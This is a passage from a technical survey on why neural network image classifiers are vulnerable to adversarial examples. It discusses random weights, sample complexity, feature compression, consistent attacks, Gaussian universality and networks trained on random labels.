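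In a small test, Daniely and Schacham trained networks with 2 to 8 layers to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones. They scaled the digits to length 28, so that a random network's margin would be about 1. For most of the 1,000 digits they attacked, they found an adversarial example within a few units. This distance is close to the margin expected for random weights, but the feature-averaging results for trained networks also predict small margins, so the test cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

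Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks stay nearly linear. Dohmatob and colleagues cover one case, the lazy regime, in which the weights stay close to their random starting values throughout training. The weights of networks that learn features of their data move further from those values. *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) derives a bound on the effect of attacks, and the initial weights influence this bound less as training continues. It also reports that longer training made networks less robust even when it improved their accuracy on unaltered data, whereas longer training should have made them more robust if leftover randomness were the main cause of fragility.

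Some randomness can survive training, as Melamed and colleagues showed for directions that the training data never use. But attacks along directions that the data do use need another explanation. Bubeck and colleagues cite experiments in which adversarial training made networks fairly robust to a single gradient step, while attacks with several steps still succeeded. In those networks, the gradient at the input is a poor guide to the nearest adversarial example, so the networks can't be nearly linear.

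### Classifiers that withstand large noise

In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested attacks and random noise on the same images. They trained a separate network for each pair of classes in CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small grey images of clothing) and a set of German traffic sign images, and also used two existing ImageNet networks. For each image that a gradient-based attack could fool, they tried 2,000 random perturbations from a ball whose radius was a multiple of the attack's length.

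The table shows their results for test images. The noise columns give the share of vulnerable images for which at least one of the 2,000 perturbations changed the answer. The last column shows what that share would be if the boundary were flat and the attack had found the shortest perturbation.

| Data | Dimensions | Fooled by attack | Noise 5 times as long | Noise 10 times as long | Flat boundary, 10 times |
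| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 53% | 13% | 57% | 99% |
| Traffic signs | 2,700 | 77% | 5% | 36% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90% | 2.6% | 41% | 0.003% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 94% | not tested | 2.5% | almost 0 |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 97% | not tested | 1.4% | almost 0 |

A single random perturbation is much less effective than these shares suggest, because the experiment tried 2,000 on each image. The results therefore confirm that attacks are far more effective than noise, but the size of the difference does not match a flat boundary. On CIFAR-10, noise succeeded over 10,000 times as often as predicted. The prediction may be too low because the attack missed shorter perturbations. If every perturbation it found was 1.6 times as long as necessary, the flat-boundary prediction would rise to 41%. On Fashion-MNIST, noise succeeded less often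 than predicted, and missed shorter perturbations would make that discrepancy larger, so the boundaries there probably bend away from many of the images.

Sutton and colleagues also added random noise to CIFAR-10 images during training. Even large noise did little to reduce the networks' vulnerability to attacks, and it greatly lowered their accuracy.

#### What a noise test can establish

Resistance to random noise is weak evidence of robustness to attacks. With a flat boundary in 150,528 dimensions, a tester would need about 10³²⁹ random perturbations, each ten times as long as the attack, to expect one failure. Nor does it show that anything is wrong with a classifier if noise must be much longer than an attack to cause an error. For a linear classifier, it must be about 388 times as long whether the margin is 1 or 50.

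Even the best possible classifier can be vulnerable to small, deliberately chosen changes while resisting much larger random ones. In one of Sutton and colleagues' models, the two classes fill balls of radius 1 whose centres are a distance 2ε apart, and the most accurate classifier is the flat boundary halfway between them. If points are spread evenly through each ball, with ε = 0.05 in d = 150,528 dimensions, this classifier is almost never wrong, yet nearly every point lies about 0.05 from the boundary. Random noise 50 times as long as that distance changes the answer with probability below one in a trillion. A different classifier would not help much, because moving a point by 0.1 can make it an equally typical member of the other class.

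The difference disappears when margins are extremely small. Sutton and colleagues construct a case in which the typical distance to the boundary shrinks towards zero as the dimension grows, and the probability that random noise causes an error does not shrink. A noise test can therefore rule out very small margins. For example, if the boundary is flat and random noise of length 100 changes the answer less than 1% of the time in 150,528 dimensions, the margin is at least 0.6.

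## What follows if the class signal lies in a random direction?

The theorems about random weights hold for any input. In other models, the randomness is in the data instead. An unknown random direction separates the classes, and the classifier has to find it from examples.

### More examples for robustness than for accuracy

In the model of Schmidt and colleagues, the two classes are Gaussian clouds centred at a random vector θ and at −θ. Each of the d coordinates of θ is drawn from a standard Gaussian, so θ has length about √d. The noise has standard deviation σ in every coordinate. A simple learner multiplies each training input by its label, averages the results and uses the average as the weight vector of a linear classifier.

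When d = 3,072 and σ = 4.83, the noise in a typical coordinate is almost five times as large as the signal. One training example then gives a poor estimate of θ, but the errors mostly cancel when the classifier adds up all 3,072 coordinates, so the classifier labels 99% of new inputs correctly. An attacker who can change every coordinate by 0.25 can choose the signs of the changes so that their effects all add up.

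| Training examples | Error without attack | Error under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 49% |
| 2 | 0.06% | 17% |
| 3 | 0.005% | 6% |
| 5 | almost 0 | 0.6% |

A classifier that knew θ would make almost no errors under the same attack, so the failures come from having too few examples.

Schmidt and colleagues prove in general that one example is enough for 99% accuracy if σ is at most a small constant times d^(1/4). They also prove that if the attacker can change each coordinate by ε, where ε is at most 1/4 but not extremely small, averaging a constant times ε²√d examples gives 99% accuracy under attack. With fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, every learning algorithm has an expected error under attack of at least (1 − 1/d)/2, which is close to the error of 1/2 from always giving the same answer.

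#### Why the bound averages over θ

No such bound could hold for a single fixed θ, because a "learning algorithm" could ignore the data and always output the best classifier for that θ. Drawing θ at random rules this out. The proof then has three steps:

1. Fix the training examples and ask what they reveal about θ. The best estimate, z̄, is the learner's average shrunk towards zero, and the remaining uncertainty is Gaussian.
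2. Given only the training set, a new input of class +1 comes from a Gaussian cloud centred at z̄, and one of class −1 comes from an identical cloud centred at −z̄.
3. The attacker subtracts z̄ from inputs of class +1 and adds it to inputs of class −1. Both clouds are now centred at zero, so no classifier can tell them apart.

The attack is within the limit if no coordinate of z̄ is larger than ε. A typical coordinate has size √(n/(σ² + n)), where n is the number of examples. In the case above, this is 0.20 after one example and 0.90 after 100, so the attacker must make larger changes when there are more data.

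The factor log d appears because even the largest coordinate of z̄ must be no larger than ε. After one example, the largest coordinate is about 0.75, so the proof gives no guarantee at ε = 0.25, although the averaging classifier already fails at that ε.

The attack removes only the part of the signal learned from the training set. After one example, that is about 4% of θ, so anyone who knew θ could still classify the changed inputs almost perfectly. The perturbation also depends only on the training set, so it works against every learning algorithm. This gives a simple explanation of why an attack made for one network often works against another.

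#### Prior knowledge and unlabelled data

The lower bound applies to algorithms that must work for most directions θ. Schmidt and colleagues point out that an algorithm with prior information about the right θ could avoid the bound, and suggest that building more of this information into networks might make them more robust. For example, if the learner knows that θ lies in a particular 100-dimensional subspace, projecting the training input onto that subspace keeps all of the signal and removes about 97% of the squared noise. In the example with d = 3,072, a single training input is then enough to reduce the error under attack to less than one in a million.

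The extra inputs do not need labels in this model. A classifier trained on one labelled example is right about 99% of the time, so the learner can use it to label new inputs and then average them. The 1% of wrong labels shrinks the signal in the average by only about 2%. Unlabelled inputs are almost as useful as labelled ones, but the lower bound still applies to the total number of inputs, because a learner given all the labels could ignore them.

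#### Binary data and image tests

The result also depends on the kind of noise. In a second model from Schmidt and colleagues, every coordinate of θ and of the inputs is +1 or −1, and each coordinate of an input agrees with its class slightly more than half the time. One example again gives 99% accuracy, and linear classifiers again need many more for robustness. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 undoes any attack with ε below 1, so it needs only one example for robustness too.

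MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding a rounding layer to a network greatly reduced the number of training images it needed to become robust. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose colour images are far from binary.

Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks adversarially on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of more than 600,000 house-number images. On all three data sets, reaching a given accuracy took more training images under attack than without an attack. A network trained on all of CIFAR-10 classified every training image correctly under attack, but its accuracy on test images was 47% under attack and about 87% without one. These results fit the idea that robustness needs more data, but they cannot show that the classes differ along anything like a random direction.

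### The origin of feature compression

Other results concern classifiers that have already fitted their data. *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* (Xie, Yi and colleagues, 2019) considers a classifier that first reduces an input of N numbers to M numbers and decides using only those. If the reduction is a random linear map, an attacker only needs to change the input so that its M numbers match the target's. The shortest change that does this is the projection of the difference between input and target onto M random directions, which is about √(M/N) times as long as the full difference. For N = 784 and M = 10, that is about 11% of the full length.

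Having few outputs does not by itself make a classifier fragile, although Yi, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Trust but Verify*, call fragility a necessary consequence of such compression and mention the ten outputs of an MNIST network as an example. A linear map that keeps the directions between ten class centres reduces 784 numbers to fewer than ten, and a classifier that uses it to find the nearest centre loses no robustness. The factor √(M/N) appears because the random map is chosen without regard to where the classes are.

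Gao and colleagues later tried to show that networks have to use a bad direction. They analysed two data sets and compared the network with the minimum-distance classifier in each.

### One class per random point

The first data set has d random Gaussian points in d dimensions, each in its own class. The network has one output per class, and the theorem assumes that output i is exactly 1 at point i and 0 at the other points. The proof treats the network as linear, so these conditions determine it completely.

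The argument uses the QR decomposition, which describes the points in a convenient set of perpendicular axes:

1. Choose the first axis along the first point. Choose each later axis along the part of the next point that is perpendicular to all earlier points. The last point is then the only one with a component along the last axis.
2. In these axes, most coordinates of the last point are standard Gaussian numbers, including the last one apart from its sign. The last coordinate therefore has a typical size of 1, while the whole point has length about √d.
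3. The output for the last class has to be 0 at every other point, so it can depend only on the last axis. It ignores the rest of the point.
4. The attacker replaces the point's last two coordinates with those of the second-to-last point. The output for the correct class falls from 1 to 0, and the output for the other class becomes 1.

The squared length of this perturbation averages 4 in any dimension, so its typical length is 2. The minimum-distance classifier withstands perturbations of length up to about √(d/2), which is 19.8 for d = 784. Gao and colleagues extend the argument to deeper linear networks and to points passed through several random linear maps.

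The number of classes matters a great deal here. With n classes, each output has to be zero at n − 1 points, which leaves d − n + 1 free directions. If the network uses the shortest weights that give the exact outputs, the shortest perturbation that swaps two given classes has a typical length of √((d − n + 1)/2). For d = 784:

| Classes, with one point each | Perturbation needed |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 19.7 |
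| 100 | 18.5 |
| 392 | 14.0 |
| 700 | 6.5 |
| 784 | 0.7 |

With ten classes, the linear network is almost as robust as the minimum-distance classifier, even though its outputs are still exact. The fragility in the theorem comes from requiring exact outputs at as many points as there are dimensions.

### Exponentially many points

The second data set has only two classes but 2ᵈ points. Each point is x = Az, where A is a d-by-d matrix of standard Gaussian numbers and every coordinate of z is +1 or −1. Each point is therefore the sum of the d random columns of A, each with a plus or minus sign, and the sign of the last column is the label.

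If a linear network outputs the label exactly at all these points, its output can vary only along the single direction perpendicular to the first d − 1 vectors. The last vector has length about √d, but its component in that direction is only about 1. The attacker can therefore reach the boundary with a perturbation of typical size 1, and can swap the two outputs by doubling that perturbation.

Changing the label without changing any other sign requires moving x by twice the last vector, a distance of about 2√d. Gao and colleagues prove that the distance between the classes is at least a constant times √d. For d = 784, the inputs have length about 784, the minimum-distance classifier withstands perturbations of about 28, and the linear network withstands perturbations of about 1. Relative to the input's length, this weakness is larger than in the theorems about random weights, where the perturbations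 are of order ‖x‖/√d instead of ‖x‖/d.

Relaxing the exact-output condition would help little here, because the main restriction in this data set is that the classifier must be linear. A flat boundary still has to keep all 2ᵈ points on the correct sides, and the largest possible margin is roughly 2 for d = 784, by a random-matrix estimate.

The minimum-distance classifier is nonlinear and hard to compute. It has to find the nearest of the 2ᵈ points, a problem that also arises in decoding wireless signals and is NP-hard in general. The benchmark shows how much robustness is possible, but not that a network of reasonable size could achieve it.

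#### A local version for nonlinear networks

Gao and colleagues also consider any network that is nearly linear close to an input. Suppose that a small step v would move the input closer to another class. The attacker can give the two classes' outputs the values they would have after v by adding only the projection of v onto the plane spanned by the two outputs' gradients.

If the two gradients and v are independent Gaussian vectors, the projection is about √(2/d) times as long as v, or 5% of v's length for d = 784. But this independence is a strong assumption, because it implies that moving towards another class is as likely to raise the network's score for the original class as to lower it. The network would then have learned nothing about the difference between the two classes.

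### Tests on trained networks

For the linear test, Gao and colleagues generated the second data set with d = 12 and multiplied every vector except the last by 5. They then trained networks with 3,000 hidden neurons and no activation function on all 4,096 points. The theory predicts the ratio of the network's margin to that of the minimum-distance classifier. They compared this prediction with the measured cosine of the angle between the network's weight direction and the last vector.

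Of 50 runs, 20 reached full training accuracy. In 18 of these, the weights also pointed almost exactly in the predicted direction, and the measured ratio averaged 0.3645, against a predicted average of 0.3280. The mean absolute difference was 0.0367, almost the same as the difference between the two averages, so nearly all of these networks were slightly more robust than predicted. The predicted ratio for a random matrix averages 0.235, which suggests that training succeeded more often on the easier matrices.

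One run in a separate set of ten shows the effect of the exact-output condition. The predicted ratio was 0.07, but the measured ratio was 0.78. Although the network classified every training point correctly, its weights were almost perpendicular to the predicted direction. In only 12 dimensions, a linear classifier can sometimes separate the classes by a much wider margin if its outputs don't have to be exactly +1 and −1. The averages over 18 runs leave out cases like this one.

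ReLU networks gave similar results. Across 50 accurate networks with d = 12, the mean local ratio was about 0.33 at every position between two points of opposite classes. In attacks on networks with d = 17, the successful perturbations averaged 0.155 and 0.146 times the length of the last vector for the two classes, against predictions of 0.153 and 0.150. These networks could have learned a curved, more robust boundary, but the one they learned was about as fragile as predicted for a linear boundary.

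#### Digits and photographs

For MNIST, Gao and colleagues erased part of a 7 until a six-layer network classified it as a 1. They took half the distance between the two images as the smallest change that would make a person see a 1. For ImageNet, they paired photographs of English springers with the nearest photographs of Afghan hounds and attacked a standard network, Inception-ResNet-v2. They again used half the distance between the paired images as the benchmark.

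The table gives all attack lengths as fractions of that benchmark. The first prediction is the cosine of the angle between the network's gradient at the image and the difference between the two images. The second is the total change in the network's score along the straight line from one image to the other, divided by the slope at the start.

| Image | Cosine at the image | Prediction from the whole line | Actual attack |
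| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digit 1 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Digit 2 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Digit 3 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Digit 4 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.82 |
| Digit 5 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Photograph 1 | 0.001 | 0.077 | 0.059 |
| Photograph 2 | 0.0004 | 0.035 | 0.072 |
| Photograph 3 | 0.0008 | 0.039 | 0.061 |
| Photograph 4 | 0.001 | 0.081 | 0.068 |

(The last column for the photographs follows from the attack lengths and image distances that Gao and colleagues list. Their printed ratios for the first two, 0.072 and 0.083, do not match those distances.)

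The simple cosine is close to the actual attack for only one digit. It is too small by a factor of about two or more for the other digits, and about 50 or more for the photographs. The prediction from the whole line is more accurate. Adding up the changes along a line gives the difference between the network's scores at its two ends, whatever the angles on the way, and dividing that difference by the initial slope gives the right attack length for any function that is nearly linear over the attack. Agreement with the actual attack is therefore evidence of local linearity, which Gao and colleagues need for their argument, but it does not show that compression is the cause.

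The random-gradient assumption also fails for the digits, whose cosines are six to nine times the typical value of 0.036 for random directions. The photographs' cosines are close to those of random directions. But two photographs of dogs differ in background, pose and lighting as well as breed, so even a good classifier's gradient should have a small cosine with the difference between them.

### Is compression the root cause?

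For a linear classifier, the margins of two points on opposite sides of the boundary add up to L·cos θ, where L is the distance between the points and θ is the angle between their difference and the weight vector. The margins are therefore small relative to L exactly when the cosine is small. Showing that compression causes fragility requires explaining why training produces small cosines. The two data sets provide an explanation, but only under their own assumptions. None of the image tests varied the amount of compression to see whether robustness changed with it.

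The benchmark is also doubtful for photographs. Paleka and Sanyal noted that in CIFAR-10, images from different classes are about as close together as images from the same class, so a minimum-distance classifier can hardly be optimal there. Half the distance to an Afghan hound photograph may also be far more than is needed to make the springer look like a hound, because much of that distance comes from differences in the background.

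An attack can be much shorter than the random noise a classifier withstands, but Gao and colleagues point out that this is also true of the minimum-distance classifier. The data sets therefore rule out this difference as an explanation of why networks are less robust than that classifier. Gao and colleagues also disagree with Ilyas and colleagues, who attribute adversarial examples to useful but fragile features in the data. In the second data set, the fragile feature is the small part of the last vector that remains after removing its overlap with the others. A robust classifier needs that part as well as the rest of the vector.

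Some accounts of compression are less confident. Gao, Lu and colleagues (2026) summarise the analysis in *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility*, though the full paper is titled *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural networks* (2026). *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, by Barsbey, Ribeiro and colleagues, studies networks in which a few neurons or directions carry most of the weight, and shows that this structure can create a small number of highly sensitive directions. That supports a link between some kinds of compression and fragility, but does not establish that compression is the only cause.

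### Attacks that preserve the true class

When a model defines classes only at its data points, it is hard to tell whether a perturbation preserves the true class. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2026) avoids this problem with a linear rule that labels every possible input. The true label depends on the score w\*·x, while the classifier uses a learned weight vector w. An attack is called consistent if it changes the classifier's answer but leaves the true score unchanged.

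If the true label of any input x in the 2ᵈ-point example is the sign of the last coordinate of A⁻¹x, the linear network classifies every input correctly. Every perturbation that changes its answer also changes the true label, so no consistent attack exists. The network is fragile only if the true class of a perturbed input is the class of the nearest data point. Both labeling rules agree on all 2ᵈ original points, so we cannot tell from the data which is correct.

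A consistent attack must be perpendicular to w\*, so it can use only the part of w that is perpendicular to w\*. If the angle between the two vectors is θ, the shortest consistent attack is 1/sin θ times as long as the shortest unrestricted one. For Gaussian inputs with the same variance in every direction and noise-free labels, the classifier's ordinary error is θ/π, so we can calculate 1/sin θ from its accuracy. The last column below gives the share of inputs with a consistent attack of length 10 in 150,528 dimensions, where the inputs have length 388.

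| Ordinary error | Length relative to an unrestricted attack | Inputs with a consistent attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 3.2 times | 99.8% |
| 5% | 6.4 times | 88% |
| 1% | 32 times | 25% |
| 0.1% | 318 times | 2.5% |

An unrestricted attack of this length succeeds on almost every input, even against the perfect classifier, because it can move the input across the true boundary. The usual measure of robust error counts these crossings as failures. Consistent attacks are harder to find, but on most inputs, one shorter than 3% of the input's length can still fool a classifier with 95% accuracy.

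Keeping the true score fixed is stricter than keeping the true label fixed, because many inputs could move some distance along w\* without crossing the true boundary. Vilucchio and colleagues therefore treat their measure as a lower bound on real vulnerability and the usual robust error as an upper bound.

More data turn w towards w\*, so consistent attacks become longer. But if the coordinates of w\* can take any value, even the best possible learner still has some error when the number of examples is proportional to d, and this error shrinks only in inverse proportion to the number of examples per dimension. Like Schmidt and colleagues, Vilucchio and colleagues therefore attribute part of the vulnerability to a direction that the data have not yet determined.

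They also study classifiers that receive many noisy features computed from a smaller set of hidden variables, which the attacker can change. Over the range they plotted, adding features lowered the total error under consistent attacks but slightly raised the share of inputs classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. With extremely many features, both trends reverse. Studies of whether larger models are more robust can therefore reach opposite conclusions if they use different measures or ranges of model size.

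Vulnerability also depends on how the inputs vary. When most of the variance lies in a few directions and w\* points along the largest of them, consistent attacks succeed less often. The classifier is most vulnerable when its errors lie in directions in which the data hardly vary. Those errors barely affect its predictions on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can move an input just as far in those directions as in any other.

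## Do real images with random labels behave like Gaussian data with random labels?

Many of the theorems so far assume Gaussian or spherical inputs. We can test that assumption on its own by giving real images coin-flip labels and comparing the results with the theory for Gaussian data. A quantity shows Gaussian universality when it is the same on real data as on Gaussian data with the same covariance (the variances and correlations of the coordinates). With random labels, the training loss of a linear classifier is nearly the same on both. This result does not automatically extend to the classifier's margin, and deep networks need separate evidence.

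### The training loss of linear classifiers

Gerace and colleagues consider a linear classifier whose weight vector w minimises the average loss on n training points plus a penalty of λ‖w‖²/2. The inputs have p coordinates, and the theory applies when n and p are large and their ratio α = n/p is fixed.

If the inputs form several Gaussian clusters with the same covariance, the minimum training loss on random labels is provably the same as for a single Gaussian cluster with that covariance. The positions of the clusters make no difference because about half the points in each cluster have the label +1, so raising the scores of a whole cluster does not lower the loss on average.

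When the penalty shrinks to zero, the covariance no longer matters either. If we double one coordinate of every input, the classifier can halve the corresponding weight and produce the same scores. It can undo any stretching of the data in this way, as long as the data vary in all p directions.

For the square loss, ½(w·x − y)², the minimum is then

½(1 − 1/α)

for α above 1, and zero otherwise. At α = 2, for example with 1,568 images of 784 pixels, the loss is ½(1 − ½) = 0.25. A classifier that always outputs zero has a loss of 0.5.

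This formula has a geometric explanation. The n labels form a vector of squared length n, and the scores a linear classifier can give the n points fill a p-dimensional subspace. On average, a share p/n of a random label vector's squared length lies in that subspace. The best fit removes this share and leaves 1 − p/n = 1 − 1/α.

The explanation uses only the number of directions in which the data vary, so the formula holds for any full-rank inputs. A match between images and theory in this case is therefore not evidence that images resemble Gaussian data. Nor is a match with the limit of n = 2p for separating random labels, which Thomas Cover derived in 1965 for any points in general position. Tests with a penalty or a different loss are more informative, for example the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·(w·x)), which is zero only if the score is at least 1 on the correct side.

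### Tests on images

Gerace and colleagues first passed most of their images through a fixed feature map, partly because some MNIST pixels are always zero, so the raw images do not have full rank. For MNIST and greyscale CIFAR-10, they computed random features by multiplying each image by a random Gaussian matrix and applying a nonlinear function to each entry of the product, as the first layer of an untrained network does. For Fashion-MNIST, they used the wavelet scattering transform, a set of hand-designed filters.

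They then trained linear classifiers on coin-flip labels with the square loss and the hinge loss, at several penalty strengths. On their plots, the measured losses were indistinguishable from the Gaussian predictions. A further test, which included the logistic loss, gave the same result on 100,000 small ImageNet photographs.

Random features might make images more Gaussian, so it matters whether raw pixels also behave like Gaussian data. For raw pixels, Gerace and colleagues found very small deviations from Gaussian behaviour, which they attribute to differences in covariance between the classes. In raw CIFAR-10 images, the correlations for aeroplanes look different from those for cars and trucks, but after either feature map they look alike.

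Their counterexample confirms that such differences can matter. It has two clusters with the same centre, one varying mainly in the coordinates where the other hardly varies. The training loss differs only slightly from that of a single Gaussian with the same overall covariance, even though they tuned the example to make the difference visible.

### When the labels depend on the inputs

Universality is harder to obtain when the labels carry information. In *Are Gaussian data all you need?*, Pesce, Krzakala and colleagues (2023) labelled images using a noisy linear rule with a random direction. When they applied random feature maps to the images, the training and test errors on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 matched the Gaussian theory.

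They also tried greyscale CIFAR-10 with wavelet scattering, with orthogonal random projections and with no feature map. The training error still matched, but the test error clearly did not. The training error had to match because these tests used the square loss with almost no penalty. A linear classifier can reproduce the linear rule exactly, which leaves only the noise, and the fit absorbs a share p/n of that noise whatever the inputs look like. Only the test error could therefore test universality in this experiment, and by that measure universality failed.

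A randomly drawn rule also has little to do with the structure of the images, because its direction is almost perpendicular to the differences between any few cluster centres. Pesce and colleagues calculate what happens when the rule is aligned with the clusters instead. Take two clusters with unit variance in every direction, each centred at distance 1 from their midpoint, with α = 1.2, λ = 0.7 and no noise. By their formula, the error is 11% lower if the rule points from one centre to the other than if it is perpendicular to that line. (In this example, a single Gaussian would give the same reduction if its covariance included the spread between the two centres.)

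A Gaussian model with the same covariance as the data does not always predict accuracy correctly. Mai and Liao (2024), in *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures*, build each input from independent factors, a few of which carry information about the class. They prove that accuracy matches the Gaussian prediction if and only if the noise in those few factors is Gaussian. The other factors can have almost any distribution.

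For example, suppose one factor equals √2 times the label plus noise of variance 1. If the noise is always +1 or −1, the factor is 0.41 or 2.41 for class +1 and −0.41 or −2.41 for class −1, so its sign always matches the class. If the noise is Gaussian, the sign is wrong 7.9% of the time, even though the means and covariances are the same in both cases.

Mai and Liao also show that, despite this difference, training with the square loss on the real data or on its Gaussian equivalent gives equally good classifiers for the same test set in the limit of large n and p. The logistic loss can use the extra information, and in one of their simulations it outperformed the square loss even when the square loss had the best possible penalty.

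More recent work has found further failures. *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) studies a family of losses starting at the square loss, and finds that Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance predicted performance correctly only for the square loss. According to *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (2025), replacing random features with Gaussian ones can fail even when the inputs are Gaussian. This happens when the problem grows with the square of the input dimension, because the labels then contain nonlinear structure that the Gaussian model leaves out.

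Random labels are the most favourable case for universality because they don't push the classifier towards any unusual direction in the data. The classifier's score is then a sum of many small contributions, which tends to be Gaussian within each cluster even if the individual pixels are not. True labels, however, can pull the weights towards the directions in which the images are least Gaussian.

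### Why equal losses do not mean equal margins

The margin, which is a point's score divided by the length of w, still depends on the covariance even though rescaling removes it from the loss. If one coordinate shrinks to a tenth of its size, a classifier can keep all its scores by making the corresponding weight ten times as large. But an attacker can then change the score by the same amount with a tenth of the perturbation to that coordinate.

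*The generalization error of max-margin linear classifiers* (Montanari, Ruan and colleagues, 2019) extended Gardner's margin calculation to Gaussian data with unequal variances. The table shows the results of this kind of calculation for random labels in 784 dimensions. The middle column repeats the earlier values for equal variances. In the last column, 86 directions hold 90% of the variance, as Melamed and colleagues report for MNIST, and the other 698 share the rest equally. The inputs have a typical length of 28 in both cases.

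| Random labels fitted | Best margin, equal variances | Best margin, 90% of variance in 86 directions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 407 | 1.0 | 0.39 |
| 784 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

The classifier fits every label in all six cases, so the training losses are identical. The margins differ most for larger training sets because the classifier can fit only about 172 random labels using 86 directions. To fit more, it has to rely on directions in which the inputs hardly vary, so small changes in those directions have a large effect on its output.

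New inputs are also more exposed to attack when the variances are unequal. In Vilucchio and colleagues' formulas for Gaussian inputs, the share of inputs within an attacker's reach depends on the attack's length divided by the standard deviation of the inputs along w. With 407 training labels, an attack of length 0.5 changes the answer on 38% of new inputs if the variances are equal and on about 70% if they are not.

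Margins could still be universal in the weaker sense of matching those of Gaussian data with the same covariance. Montanari, Ruan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality of max-margin classifiers*, proved this for random features of Gaussian inputs and for inputs with independent coordinates. They explain that matching losses do not imply matching margins, because the training loss averages over all points, while the best margin depends on the worst-placed ones. Among 10,000 points, a single point that falls short of a target margin by 0.1 adds only one millionth to the average squared shortfall, but makes that margin unattainable. Their proof therefore has to show that the number of points exactly at the margin is proportional to n, so that a few unusual points cannot determine it.

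Neither of these cases covers real photographs, and Gerace and colleagues measured losses, not margins. Their tests with a penalty provide indirect evidence about margins. If two data sets give the same loss at every penalty strength, the weight vectors fitted to them must also have the same length, because the rate at which the loss rises with the penalty depends only on how fast the weights shrink. But the tests covered a limited number of strengths, and a few badly placed images could reduce the margin without visibly changing the loss.

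### What deep networks do with random labels

Deep networks can fit random labels on far more images than a linear classifier can. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced all 50,000 training labels in CIFAR-10 with random ones and trained standard networks without changing their settings. The table compares the results with those of the same networks trained on true labels, without data augmentation or a weight penalty.

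| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 100% | 9.8% | 85.8% |
| AlexNet | 1.39 million | 99.8% | 9.9% | 76.1% |
| Three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 100% | 10.5% | 52.4% |
| One hidden layer | 1.21 million | 99.3% | 10.6% | 50.5% |

On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of more than a million random labels from 1,000 classes. Training took only a small constant factor longer than on true labels.

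All of these CIFAR-10 networks have far more parameters than fitting the labels requires. Zhang and colleagues construct a two-layer network that can fit any labels on n points in d dimensions with 2n + d parameters, which is about 100,000 here. But if every pixel value counts as a dimension, the networks have far fewer than the 100 million or more parameters that Bubeck and Sellke's theorem suggests for a smooth fit. The experiment confirms that deep networks can memorise random labels on real images, but it does not show that memorising them makes the networks fragile, because Zhang and colleagues did not measure slopes or attack the networks.

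One comparison by Zhang and colleagues suggests that the inputs affect how a deep network fits random labels. When they replaced the images with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance, the network began to fit the random labels sooner than it did on real images. They suggest that noise images are farther apart than photographs of the same class, which makes it easier to give them different labels. This is not a strict test of Gaussian universality, because the noise did not reproduce the correlations between pixels.

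#### What the first layer learns

A network trained on random labels still learns something about its inputs. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) prove that the first layer's weights align with the principal components of the data, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much of the variance each accounts for. Alignment here means that the covariance of the weights has the same principal directions as the covariance of the inputs.

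For centred Gaussian inputs, the proof relies on symmetry. Reflecting the data along any principal direction leaves their distribution unchanged. Random labels and the usual random initial weights have no preferred direction, so the distribution of the trained weights must have the same symmetry. Real images are not Gaussian, but the alignment also appeared in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, with both random and true labels. Maennel and colleagues suggest that it also occurs with true labels because a small image patch, such as 3 by 3 pixels, contains little information about the class.

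This resembles the result for linear classifiers, where only the covariance of the inputs mattered. The later layers behave differently. Maennel and colleagues trained a network first on 20,000 randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images and then on 25,000 other images. The first stage sped up the second in some set-ups, even when the new labels were also random. With a different initial weight scale and number of random classes, it slowed the second stage, because the later layers had specialised in the old labels and many of their neurons had become inactive. The covariance of the pixels is therefore not enough to explain how a deep network fits random labels. Maennel and colleagues did not test robustness.

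#### Are networks trained on random labels easier to attack?

In *Multi-attacks*, Stanislav Fort trained one ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 with its true labels and another with the labels randomly permuted. He then chose a target class for each of 128 images and searched for a single perturbation that, when added to every image, would move each one to its target. He ran the search for 500 steps and counted the images that reached their targets.

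At a given perturbation size, more images reached their targets on the network trained on permuted labels, and the final number was also higher. The attack still succeeded on at most about 80 of the 128 images. With ten classes, about 13 would match their targets by chance.

These perturbations were large. Common tests change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, whereas the plotted results in *Multi-attacks* extend to changes of about 800. An image changed that much may no longer belong to its original class. The result therefore concerns how the two networks divide up the space of images, and provides little evidence about adversarial examples in the usual sense.

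The test uses one perturbation for all the images, which also complicates the comparison. A network trained on true labels tends to respond similarly to two photographs of dogs, so the same perturbation will probably push both towards the same class. A network that has memorised random labels already separates the two photographs, so one perturbation can more easily push them towards different targets. This network could score higher on the test even if its images were no closer to a decision boundary. Measuring the shortest successful perturbation for each image separately would avoid this problem.

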